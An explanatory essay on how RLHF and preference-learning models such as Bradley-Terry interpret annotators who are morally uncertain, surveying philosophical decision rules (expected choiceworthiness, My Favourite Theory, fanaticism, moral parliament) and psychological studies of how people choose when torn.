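# Learning values from people who are themselves morally uncertain

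## How machines learn values from human choices, and what moral uncertainty is

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people value from their choices, comparisons or ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to shape the behaviour of chatbots. People compare a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards the kind of output they preferred. Most such systems use mathematics that treats people as having settled values, which they report with some random error. This is often a poor description of how people answer moral questions. Many people are unsure what is right, so they contradict themselves, decline to choose, or take a long time to answer. What a system learns from this behaviour depends on what its designers assumed was causing it.

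Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move a frail parent into care against the parent's wishes. Reply A puts the parent's safety first, while reply B puts the parent's wishes first. An annotator, a person whose comparisons or ratings serve as training data, reads both and has to say which is better.

### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF took its modern form in work on video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which they preferred, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and to the open-ended requests that its customers typed in. They called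 the result InstructGPT. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs from best to worst. Every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine outputs give 36), and on these pairs the researchers trained a reward model: a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score.
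3. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts with no human looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so a reply can score highly even if they would not like it. The researchers therefore reduced the score by a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its step-one version. The procedure worked well by the standard they set, since contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

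These three steps remain the textbook recipe, but developers now repeat them, updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one stage of training among several, alongside training on problems whose answers a computer can check. It also reports that AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made. Even so, leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. No computer can check the right answer about the frail parent, so training on questions like that has to rely on somebody's judgement.

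### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn comparisons into scores, the designers need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if A's score is higher by 1, and to 0.95 if it is higher by 3. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so we can't tell from a score alone whether a reply is good or bad.

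Training begins with arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave the chosen reply a probability of 0.73, but 1.31 if it gave that reply only 0.27, and the higher loss produces a larger correction. Over many comparisons, the scores settle at values that reproduce the observed frequencies. If annotators pick A over B 60 times out of 100, the loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of 0.6.

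Up to this point, the size of the gap between the scores still reflects how the annotators split, but step three mostly removes that information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) restates a known result: if that step runs to its optimum, the trained model's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score/penalty strength), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.02. With that value and a gap of 0.41, if the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, the optimum favours A by more than 600 million to one. Real training runs need not get that far, but a modest majority among the annotators can still become near-certainty in the chatbot.

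The formula also assumes that each reply has one underlying score and that people's preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi note that real preferences violate both assumptions.

### The rationality coefficient

A common extension adds a number β, the rationality coefficient, to say how reliably a person picks the better option:

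P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

At β = 0 the person might as well toss a coin, whatever the scores. As β grows, the person comes ever closer to always choosing the higher-scoring reply. With a gap of 1, a β of 0.5 gives A a probability of 0.62 and a β of 5 gives 0.99. The plain Bradley–Terry formula is the case β = 1. (Many papers, that of Ouyang and colleagues among them, also write β for the strength of the drift penalty, which is a different quantity.)

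This formula describes someone who has settled values and usually picks the better option, but errs more often when the options are close. Such a person is called a noisy optimizer, or Boltzmann-rational. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a justification for the formula. If we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available on average, this is the formula that adds no further assumption about how they choose.

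Choosing β is harder. It appears in the formula only as a multiplier of the gap between scores, so doubling β and halving every score leaves every prediction unchanged. β and the scores are therefore not identifiable from comparisons alone, meaning that no number of comparisons would single out one combination of the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the true scores are already known. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, ran such tasks by giving people a goal, observing how reliably their feedback served it, and fitting β to the result. Most earlier work had left β at 1 or another convenient value. Ghosal and colleagues found that guessing too high does much more damage than guessing too low. As β rises, the probability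 that the formula assigns to a mistaken answer under the person's true values shrinks exponentially, so a system with a high β treats a mistake as strong evidence for the wrong values.

That finding matters for the frail parent. If an annotator is torn and finally clicks A, a high β makes the click near-proof that A is better by the annotator's own values. A low β allows for the wavering but treats it as error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the usual practice as using a single fixed β for the overall noisiness of all the feedback, which cannot represent a person who is reliable about grammar but torn about autonomy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Boltzmann rationality represents a failure to optimize a true reward, and is not in itself a model of someone still finding out what that reward is. A rival approach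 models the person as an uncertain reasoner who divides belief between moral views and chooses in light of that division.

### Moral and empirical uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is being unsure what is right or valuable, while empirical uncertainty is being unsure of the facts. The forum post *Value uncertainty* treats how likely a nuclear war would be to cause human extinction as an empirical question, and whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally as a moral one. The annotator who reads the two replies may face both kinds of uncertainty at once. A doctor could narrow down the factual question of how likely the parent is to have a bad fall at home. But knowing the exact odds would not settle whether preventing the fall justifies overriding the parent's refusal.

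Suppose the annotator has credence 0.6 that welfare should decide the matter and credence 0.4 that autonomy should, where credence means degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Reply A is better if welfare should decide, and reply B is better if autonomy should.

How often an annotator with these credences chooses A depends on how they act under moral uncertainty, so the numbers don't predict that they will choose it six times in ten. An annotator who always acts on the likelier view would choose A every time, while one who thinks that overriding a refusal would be a very grave wrong, if it is wrong at all, might choose B every time. Philosophers disagree about which rule a person in this position ought to follow. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two options' scores, so it doesn't represent the credences under either rule.

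Someone else could behave in the same way without being uncertain at all. The term *value uncertainty* describes a woman who values both maximizing welfare and absolutely respecting rights. She does not wonder which of the two she "really" holds, even though they conflict. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then measure how much each value matters to her, and reflection need not change them. The post's author offers this as a new way of sorting existing ideas and disclaims expertise, so it carries little authority, but it raises a real difficulty for a learning system, because the two people may leave identical records of their choices.

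### Four signals, and what training does with them

An annotator is inconsistent when they give different answers to the same question or an equivalent one. They might pick reply A on Monday and reply B on Thursday, or switch from A to B when the replies appear in the opposite order. If both answers enter the training data, they count as two conflicting comparisons, which on their own would pull the scores of A and B together until they were equal. An accidental click on one of the two days would have the same effect. Inconsistency usually goes unnoticed, however. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor to save money, and a single answer can't show whether that person would answer differently another time.

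Indecision is declining to prefer either option when allowed to, for example by asking for a coin flip. Projects differ in how they handle it. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They recorded the first answer as an even split between the clips and left the second out of the database. *RENEW* (2026) also records ties as an even split, using labels of 0, 1 and 0.5. An even split still affects training, because it teaches the reward model to give both options the same score. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped them before training the reward model. Other teams don't offer ties at all. Lambert describes an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, that has no midpoint. The developers then reduced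 these graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected". An annotator with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore has to pick a side, and a reluctant preference for A produces the same training example as an emphatic one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the main drawback of pairwise comparison is that it may hide how strong a preference is.

Researchers usually ignore hesitation, meaning slowness to answer as measured by response time. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds on an average pair of clips, but the database recorded only the two clips and the choice, not the time. A screenshot of the InstructGPT labelling page shows the total time a contractor has spent, but the loss function uses only the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one. An annotator who picks A immediately and one who picks A after going back and forth for four minutes therefore contribute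 the same training data.

Disagreement, finally, occurs when people answer the same question differently, and it is common. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, despite having chosen them partly for their agreement with the researchers. Only one contractor compared the replies in most pairs, so disagreement appeared in the reward model's training data mainly as conflicting verdicts on similar replies, which training averaged. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average was always the right target, and suggested that when a text mostly affects a minority group, the preferences of annotators from that group might deserve more weight.

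When several people do label the same pair, developers can keep the majority answer or the proportion who chose each reply. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) allows for either a yes-or-no label or a fraction that combines several raters. If five annotators compare the replies about the frail parent and three choose A, the majority label is A, which leaves out the two who disagreed, while the fractional label of 0.6 reflects all five answers. But one torn annotator who answered the question five times and chose A three times would also produce a label of 0.6.

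## How a morally uncertain person might choose

An annotator with credence 0.6 in welfare and 0.4 in autonomy still has to click on one of the two replies about the frail parent. Philosophers have proposed several rules for how a person in this position ought to choose. Each rule can also be used to predict what the person will choose, and the predictions differ. If a system's designers assume the wrong rule, they will infer the wrong beliefs from the annotator's clicks.

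This kind of uncertainty may be common. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) argues that people should be substantially unsure about many basic moral questions. Intelligent and well-meaning people have disagreed about them for centuries. Many societies also once accepted practices that now seem repugnant, such as slavery, so some of our own convictions will probably look just as bad to our descendants.

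### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather or a financial market. Each moral view gives each option a number, its choiceworthiness, which measures how strongly the view favours that option. The person weights each number by their credence in the view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Lockhart proposed a version in 2000, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord developed the idea in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the formula, which in words is

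expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum over all views of (credence in the view × choiceworthiness of the option on that view)

With only two options, only the gap between them on each view matters. Suppose the annotator has credence 0.6 in welfare, which puts reply A ahead by 10, and 0.4 in autonomy, which puts reply B ahead by 10. A's expected lead is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 6 − 4 = +2, so the annotator should choose A. If autonomy instead puts B ahead by 20, because overriding a refusal is worse than a fall on that view, A's expected lead becomes 6 − 8 = −2 and the annotator should choose B. Their credences haven't changed, so they should choose B even though they still think welfare is more likely to be right.

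Makins gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, on which a malaria charity scores 1,000 and close relatives score 10, and credence 0.6 in a family-centred view, on which the charity scores 40 and the relatives 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 424 and the relatives' is 40, so the money should go to the charity even though the winner thinks the family-centred view is more likely.

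The rule can also favour a compromise that is not the best option under any single theory. Zanetti, a philosopher of science writing for the London School of Economics, describes someone split evenly between two theories. Under one, options A, B and C have values of 100, 80 and 0, and under the other they have values of 0, 80 and 100. B has an expected value of 80, against 50 for each of the others, so the person should choose B.

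The rule is appealing partly because it accounts for how much is at stake. Makins compares someone who avoids meat because eating it might be seriously wrong, though it is probably fine, with a driver who wears a seatbelt despite not expecting a crash. Both accept a small inconvenience to avoid an unlikely disaster. The other main argument is that we use the same decision theory for elections and financial markets, so we would need a special reason to use a different one for morality. Zanetti finds this less convincing, because risk analysts often treat different kinds of uncertainty differently.

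### Comparing stakes across moral views

In the running example, doubling autonomy's gap from 10 to 20 while leaving welfare's numbers alone changed the recommendation from A to B. It is hard to say what those numbers measure, because doubling every number that autonomy assigns changes nothing in the view itself, much like switching from one unit of length to another. The view still ranks the options in the same order, and a gap that was three times as large as another still is.

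Makins calls this the scale problem and distinguishes it from the deeper problem that some moral views differ so much about what makes an option choiceworthy that there may be nothing to convert between them. Other views don't supply numbers at all. The Ten Commandments forbid coveting a neighbour's wife but give no measure of how bad that is compared with ignoring the Sabbath.

Even when two theories look alike, the obvious exchange rate between them can be absurd. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, considers total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which values the average. If one unit of total wellbeing counts the same as one unit of average wellbeing, the average view would hardly ever affect a decision, because in a population of eight billion, making one person better off by one unit raises the total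 by one but the average by only one eight-billionth. Any other rate seems arbitrary. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, gives a counter-example to maximizing expected moral value and to a wider family of rules, and attributes the failure to the assumption that comparisons between theories are meaningful.

One proposal is to put all theories on a common scale. Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories rescales each theory's values so that all theories have the same maximum and the same minimum. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's variance voting gives all theories the same variance, a measure of how widely their values are spread. Both methods are awkward for pairwise comparisons, because if the scale is set using only the two replies on the screen, every view that prefers one to the other ends up with the same gap between them. The annotator should then pick the reply favored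 by the views with more total credence, regardless of the stakes.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by setting the scale over all possible options, weighted by the credence a person would have had in them before seeing any evidence. Gustafsson objects that what someone ought to do now shouldn't depend on their initial beliefs.

Tarsney looks for common ground in the content of the theories, including the reasons behind their verdicts, instead of applying one external scale to them all. This should work best for views that share much of their content, such as two that value the same kind of wellbeing but differ in how much extra weight they give to the badly off.

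Makins proposes asking how much the person would desire an option, supposing a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. These desires belong to one person, who can compare them with each other, and they exist even for a view like the Ten Commandments. This is the most convenient proposal for a learning system, since choices might at least reveal an annotator's desires. But Makins intends the desires to reflect a balance between moral commitment and self-interest, so the stakes no longer come from morality alone, and two annotators with the same credences in the same theories could rightly choose differently.

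### My Favourite Theory

A person can also choose without comparing stakes across theories, by acting on whichever moral theory they have most credence in. Gracely proposed this rule, called My Favourite Theory, in 1996, and Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in 2014. Under it, the annotator should choose A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and raising autonomy's gap to 20 or 2,000 makes no difference. Critics consider that a defect. Gustafsson replies that "autonomy has more at stake" means nothing unless we can compare the two scales, so the objection assumes that we can, which is the point in dispute.

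The rule's result depends on how we count theories. If the annotator's 0.6 credence in welfare is split equally among three versions of it, autonomy becomes the favourite at 0.4 and the annotator should choose B, even though all three versions of welfare recommend A. Gustafsson and Torpman would count two versions as one theory only if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the versions disagree. MacAskill pointed out that this still lets a minority view win whenever the majority view comes in many slightly different forms. Gustafsson is not very worried, because he thinks that if the versions clearly belong together, there must be some principle for grouping them that the rule could adopt. That may be enough for a philosopher giving advice, but anyone predicting the annotator's choice would need to know how the annotator groups the versions.

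Gustafsson has nevertheless given up My Favourite Theory, for a different reason. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 0.6, but doesn't know which. Whichever theory gains, they will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both.

My Favourite Theory recommends the bold option in either case. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will favour it, so always being bold has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory. Always playing safe is worth 4. The numbers are the same if the second theory is true. The person can therefore see in advance that their plan is worse than playing safe according to every theory they take seriously.

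This argument never compares one theory's units with another's, so a defender of My Favourite Theory can't dismiss it by objecting to such comparisons. The person could avoid the problem by fixing a plan at the start and keeping to it, but Gustafsson thinks this means ignoring new moral evidence. The same problem affects other rules that avoid comparisons, including choosing the option most likely to be right and scoring options by their rank on each theory. Comparisons between theories look arbitrary, but a person who refuses to make them can end up with a plan that is unacceptable on all their theories.

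### Fanaticism

Even if someone solves the comparison problem and puts every view on a common scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness faces the problem of fanaticism, in which a view that a person thinks almost certainly false determines their choice because the stakes are so high on that view. Under this rule, an annotator who is 99 per cent sure of welfare, with its gap of 10, should still choose B if autonomy's gap is more than 990.

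*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right room. The left room has four residents, with a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside. The robot has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian view, which slightly favours the left room because the expected number of lives saved is two there and one in the right room. It has credence 0.01 in a view on which abandoning a person in plain sight violates a near-absolute duty.

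| | Utilitarian view (credence 0.99) | Duty-based view (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a view that it considers 99 per cent likely to be wrong. Szabo and colleagues then define the problem formally. A rule is k-fanatical if, for any views a person already holds and any set of options, one can add further views with a total credence of at most k that alone determine the ranking. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero. The proof adds a view whose smallest gap in choiceworthiness between any two options is big enough to outweigh all the other views.

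They propose two alternatives. One is a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme verdicts on each option, up to a total credence of k at the top and k at the bottom, and averages the rest. Views with a combined credence of k or less can then no longer dominate the result, though views with slightly more can. The other ranks options by their median value, weighted by credence, and is not fanatical at all. But if any view has a credence above 0.5, the median depends only on that view, however high the stakes are according to the others. For our annotator, the median always favours A, just as My Favourite Theory does. A trimmed mean with k = 0.1 discards neither view and gives the same answers as expected choiceworthiness.

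Szabo and colleagues lean towards a moderate amount of trimming, which is sensible but does not settle the value of k. Makins describes fanaticism and sensitivity to stakes as two sides of the same coin. That seems right, because a rule that lets a high-stakes view with 0.4 credence override a view with 0.6 credence needs a further reason not to let a view with 0.01 credence do the same. Makins's proposal supplies such a reason, since it lets an extreme view sway a person only as far as they would care about its demands if they supposed it true. Zanetti suggests distrusting options that look good only under one way of setting the common scale, which would exclude many extreme cases.

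### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining the theories as parties in a parliament, a metaphor he presented as roughly right but leaving much undetermined. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) fills in some of the detail. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the right choice is the one the parliament would reach. The annotator's parliament would have 60 delegates for welfare and 40 for autonomy, so welfare would always win under simple majority voting. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of being selected equals its share of the votes, so the minority always has something to bargain with.

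Suppose the annotator must also judge replies to a teacher who wants to read a pupil's diary. In the frail parent case, both views have a gap of 10, as before. In the diary case, welfare slightly favours reading the diary, with a gap of 2, and autonomy strongly opposes it, with a gap of 30. If the delegates vote on each case separately, the welfare side has a 0.6 chance of winning each vote, so its expected value is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, and the autonomy side's is 0.4 × 40 = 16. If they agree to let the welfare side decide the frail parent case and the autonomy side decide the diary case, the welfare side gets 10 and the autonomy side gets 30. Both sides do better than they would by voting separately, and nobody has to compare a unit of welfare with a unit of autonomy, because each side measures its gain on its own scale.

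Bargaining of this kind gives stakes some influence without requiring a common scale. It also reduces the threat of fanaticism, since a party with one seat in a hundred can't take over merely because its stakes are high. But the outcome depends heavily on details the metaphor leaves open, such as which questions are negotiated together and what happens if talks fail. Anyone using this model to predict an annotator's answers would have to settle those details first.

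### The view that moral uncertainty doesn't matter

Weatherson and Harman reject every method that bases the choice on credences in moral theories. On their view, you ought to do whatever the true theory requires. If autonomy is what matters, the annotator ought to choose B, even if they are 90 per cent sure that welfare should decide.

Nearly everyone accepts that factual uncertainty matters, as Theisen (2024) explains in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*. A truck driver who can't tell whether someone is standing in front of the truck shouldn't move it, even if the road happens to be clear. Philosophers disagree about whether moral uncertainty matters in the same way. Harman argues that it doesn't. If people ought to act on their moral beliefs, then someone who is certain of an appalling moral view and acts on it has done what they ought to do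 and can't be blamed. But we do blame such people, so Harman rejects the premise.

Sepielli and Geyer reply that people could be blameworthy for holding the view without good grounds, and that only justified moral mistakes would excuse people. They also question whether acting rationally frees someone from blame. Critics also object that hedging shows the wrong kind of motive. They say a good person cares about the parent's safety and dignity, and only a sort of moral fetishist cares about doing whatever turns out to be right. Tarsney defends hedging on the grounds that being rational means acting in line with your own beliefs about which options are worth choosing. An annotator who thinks B may well be a grave wrong but gives that no weight fails this standard, whichever moral theory is true.

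Both sides could be right if they are using "ought" in different senses, one for what is in fact right and the other for what makes sense given a person's beliefs. The second sense is the useful one for interpreting an annotator's choices, because people can act only on the moral beliefs they have.

### What each rule would leave in the data

We can't tell from one click on reply A which rule the annotator followed, because nearly all of the rules lead to A when the gaps are equal. The rules lead to different choices when the stakes or the credences vary. In the table, we assume two views and an annotator who applies the rule without mistakes.

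| Rule | Both gaps 10 | Autonomy's gap 20 | Credence in welfare needed to choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | A | B | above 0.5 with equal gaps, above 0.67 when autonomy's gap is 20 |
| My Favourite Theory | A | A | above 0.5, whatever the gaps |
| Parliament with proportional chances and no deals | A 60% of the time | A 60% of the time | none: the share of A's equals the credence |
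| Weatherson and Harman's standard | whatever the true view favours | the same | none: credence is irrelevant |

The cleanest test of which rule a person follows would keep their credences fixed and raise the stakes on the view they think less likely. Someone maximizing expected choiceworthiness will eventually switch to the option that view favours, but a follower of My Favourite Theory never will. Another test is to offer a compromise option. In Zanetti's example, maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the middle option, which My Favourite Theory never selects because no theory ranks it first.

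Choices made by a moral parliament are easy to misread. An annotator who picks A six times in ten looks inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the pattern would count as random error around a score gap of 0.41. If the delegates make deals, each answer also depends on which other questions the annotator had in mind, so changing the rest of the batch could change the answer. A later section covers the harder task of inferring credences from choices.

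### Do ordinary people choose this way?

Gustafsson remarks that many people handle moral uncertainty by My Favourite Theory, meaning that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to do what their theory requires. This describes people who already have a theory. In a psychology thesis, Theisen asks more basic questions about everyone else, starting with whether uncertainty about values is a distinct state of mind from uncertainty about facts.

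Theisen and Germar developed a questionnaire, the Moral Uncertainty Scale. Nine philosophers who had published on the subject rated the draft questions, and ten lay people thought aloud while answering them. In the first main study, 265 participants each described a moral question they were unsure about and completed the questionnaire with that case in mind. Their answers fell into three clusters, two about facts (missing information and unclear consequences) and one about values.

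In the second study, 402 participants each read eight scenarios written by the researchers, who varied how certain the facts were and how sharply values conflicted. The three clusters appeared again. Uncertain facts mainly raised the factual scores, and conflicting values mainly raised the value score, but each change also raised the other score somewhat. Theisen's explanation is that the scales measure how uncertain people are overall as well as what they are uncertain about. Correcting for overall certainty separated the two effects more cleanly. This is good evidence that people can be unsure about values themselves. But participants were mostly unsure how to weigh one consideration against another, and less often unsure which of two distinct theories is true. This makes them more like our annotator than like a philosopher choosing between utilitarianism and Kant.

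Theisen then ran two studies on what people think they are unsure of. Most participants didn't see their uncertainty as being about a moral fact they could get right or wrong, which is what the philosophers' rules usually assume. In the first study, participants most often described their uncertainty as ambivalence. In the second, which distinguished ambivalence more sharply from doubt about a fact, more than two thirds of answers treated it as uncertainty about their own values or their culture's. In resolving it, participants most often aimed to learn about themselves and their own views.

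The result makes a credence of 0.6 harder to interpret. For many people, the number may describe how strongly they feel pulled each way rather than a belief about moral truth. Theisen therefore warns that asking participants about moral uncertainty in percentages could mislead them. Such people may still choose as someone with real credences would, since a pull of 0.6 can be weighed against stakes in much the same way.

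The last experiment, with Andow, tested the premise of Harman's argument by asking whether lay people treat moral ignorance as an excuse. Each of 251 participants picked five actions that they considered wrong from a list of 39. In each trial, they read about someone who had done one of them, rated how much blame the person deserved, learned more, and then rated the blame again. In four of the five trials, the new information was that the person sincerely believed the action was right. The researchers varied whether the person had made a proper effort to examine the belief, and whether the moral evidence available to them had been misleading. The fifth trial was a control that measured how much ratings change when people simply answer twice.

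Overall, participants didn't treat ignorance as an excuse. Blame fell when the person had made the effort and had met with misleading evidence, but not significantly more than it did in the control trial. In two of the other three conditions, blame ended up significantly higher than in the control. Participants were more forgiving when they thought the person wasn't to blame for the belief itself, and when they found the moral question difficult. So lay people may accept blameless ignorance as an excuse in principle but rarely believe they have met a case of it.

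Theisen reads this as some support for Harman's side and a reason to doubt that lay people think people ought to act on their moral uncertainty. But it is a poor guide to how lay people choose.

 

Blaming a stranger who is certain of a false view differs from deciding what to do when torn between two views. The stranger's certainty may itself suggest bad character in a way that honest doubt does not. People can also weigh stakes in their own decisions without having an opinion on whether people should.

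There is less evidence about how people actually choose. Theisen discusses experiments by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), who gave participants dilemmas in which sacrificing some people would save others. Participants could choose intermediate options as well as the two extremes, and the researchers varied how many people each option would save or sacrifice. Participants often preferred a compromise, and their choices changed with the number of people who would be saved or sacrificed. Expected choiceworthiness predicts both results, whereas My Favourite Theory has trouble explaining the compromises unless the favourite theory itself recommends them.

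That exception matters, as Theisen points out. Some participants may have been sure that the compromise was right, while others may have chosen it because they couldn't tell which extreme was right. The experiment measured how much weight people gave to each consideration, but didn't separate how important they thought it was from how certain they were about it.

A direct test would measure credence and stakes separately and check whether their product predicts what people judge or choose. In *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty*, Theisen, Germar and Funke (2020) planned such a test, an online study of 200 undergraduates. In a thesis four years later, Theisen still described models of how people actually choose under this kind of uncertainty as largely missing.

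## Noisy optimizer or uncertain reasoner

Psychologists can't yet say how people choose when they are morally torn, but anyone who trains a system on people's choices has to assume an answer. Suppose an annotator compares the two replies about the frail parent on many occasions. They pick reply A, which puts safety first, 60 per cent of the time, and reply B, which puts the parent's wishes first, 40 per cent of the time.

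One explanation is that the annotator is a noisy optimizer whose settled values slightly favour A but who sometimes clicks the wrong reply. The Bradley–Terry formula represents this person's values with the scores of A and B, and everything else about how they choose with the rationality coefficient β.

The annotator might instead be an uncertain reasoner, with credences in several moral views and some rule for turning them into a choice. Such an annotator can also misread a reply or click carelessly, so a realistic version of this model includes some noise. But a click on B may reflect a moral view that the annotator takes seriously, rather than a mistake.

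### What mistakes can reveal

The noisy optimizer is the much simpler model. It needs a score for each option and a single β, whereas an uncertain reasoner needs a list of views, a credence in each, each view's verdict on every option, and a rule for turning these into a choice. The simpler model also applies to many kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses it to describe six, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, by treating each as a choice from a set of options.

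The noisy-optimizer model can even learn from people's mistakes. If people err more often when two options are close, their error rate shows how close the options are. Suppose option A scores higher than option B. A perfectly reliable annotator always picks A, whether the gap is 0.2 or 2, so their answers don't reveal its size. An annotator with a β of 1 picks A 55 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.2 and 88 per cent of the time when it is 2.

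In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea. Their system chooses among several human teachers, each with a known β, by working out before every question whose answer would improve its estimate most. They tested it on 21 simulated teachers, with β ranging from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether the food was vegan. The system asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs, and did better than one that always asked the most reliable teacher. Early on, it mostly chose teachers with a high β, to find out which restaurant was better. Later it turned to less reliable teachers, whose mistakes showed how much better that restaurant was.

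Barnett and colleagues also proved that, with enough random questions, the system's beliefs converge on the true values. The proof assumes that the teachers are noisy optimizers with the same values, and that the system knows each teacher's β, which must be above zero and finite. The first assumption is the doubtful one for a torn annotator. If the annotator picks B four times in ten because they take autonomy seriously, the two replies may be far apart in value on every view the annotator holds, and the "errors" don't indicate how close the replies are.

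### Estimating β

In practice, β has to be estimated. Ghosal and colleagues did this by giving people a known goal and fitting β to their feedback, using only four practice goals with five pieces of feedback on each. They found that when simulated people were very noisy, a system with the fitted β inferred their values much better than one with β left at 1, and almost as well as one given the true β.

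They then simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Fitting β still helped with people who were short-sighted and with people who attended too much to extreme moments, but not with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. For all three biases, a system that knew the exact bias often did far better. In one of the short-sighted conditions, the formula matched the person's behaviour closely and the fitted β hardly varied from goal to goal. The system still couldn't recover the true values, because many other sets of values explained the behaviour equally well. A good fit to someone's choices is therefore weak evidence that the system has learned what they care about.

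Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven real people, who guided a marker around a grid. Fitting β helped when people steered the marker themselves, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. When people only compared two routes, they made so few errors that fitting β made no difference. The sample is very small, and the researchers caution against forcing robots to treat all human behaviour as noisy optimization.

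Calibration is harder to apply to moral questions. The researchers would have to tell an annotator to judge some replies as though only autonomy mattered, then count the mistakes. This would measure how reliably the annotator applies a view they are given, but not how torn they are between views. A careful annotator might score a β of 5 on the practice questions and still split 60 to 40 over the frail parent. With that β, the formula would put the gap between A and B at only 0.08, as if the annotator found the two replies almost equally good.

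### Explaining choices by beliefs and temptations

One reason to use a richer model than a noisy optimizer is that people's mistakes can follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A system that treats departures from the person's values as random error will infer that they like smoking, because they do it so reliably. The system may predict the person's smoking perfectly and still be wrong about their values.

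Evans and colleagues modelled people who can be wrong about the facts and who give in to temptation. Their imaginary person walks around a small town looking for lunch. The person has a value for each restaurant, beliefs about which restaurants are open, and a tendency to overvalue whatever is close. The model represents this tendency with a standard formula that multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Someone like this may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Only some of the modelled people foresee their own weakness. The model also has a noise parameter, which works like β.

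The system then calculates how probable the observed walk would be under every combination of values, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise, and updates the probability of each combination accordingly. If someone heads for the vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, the likely explanations are that their choices are very noisy or that they prefer the café and didn't foresee the temptation. If someone takes a long detour to the café, they may be avoiding the doughnuts, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

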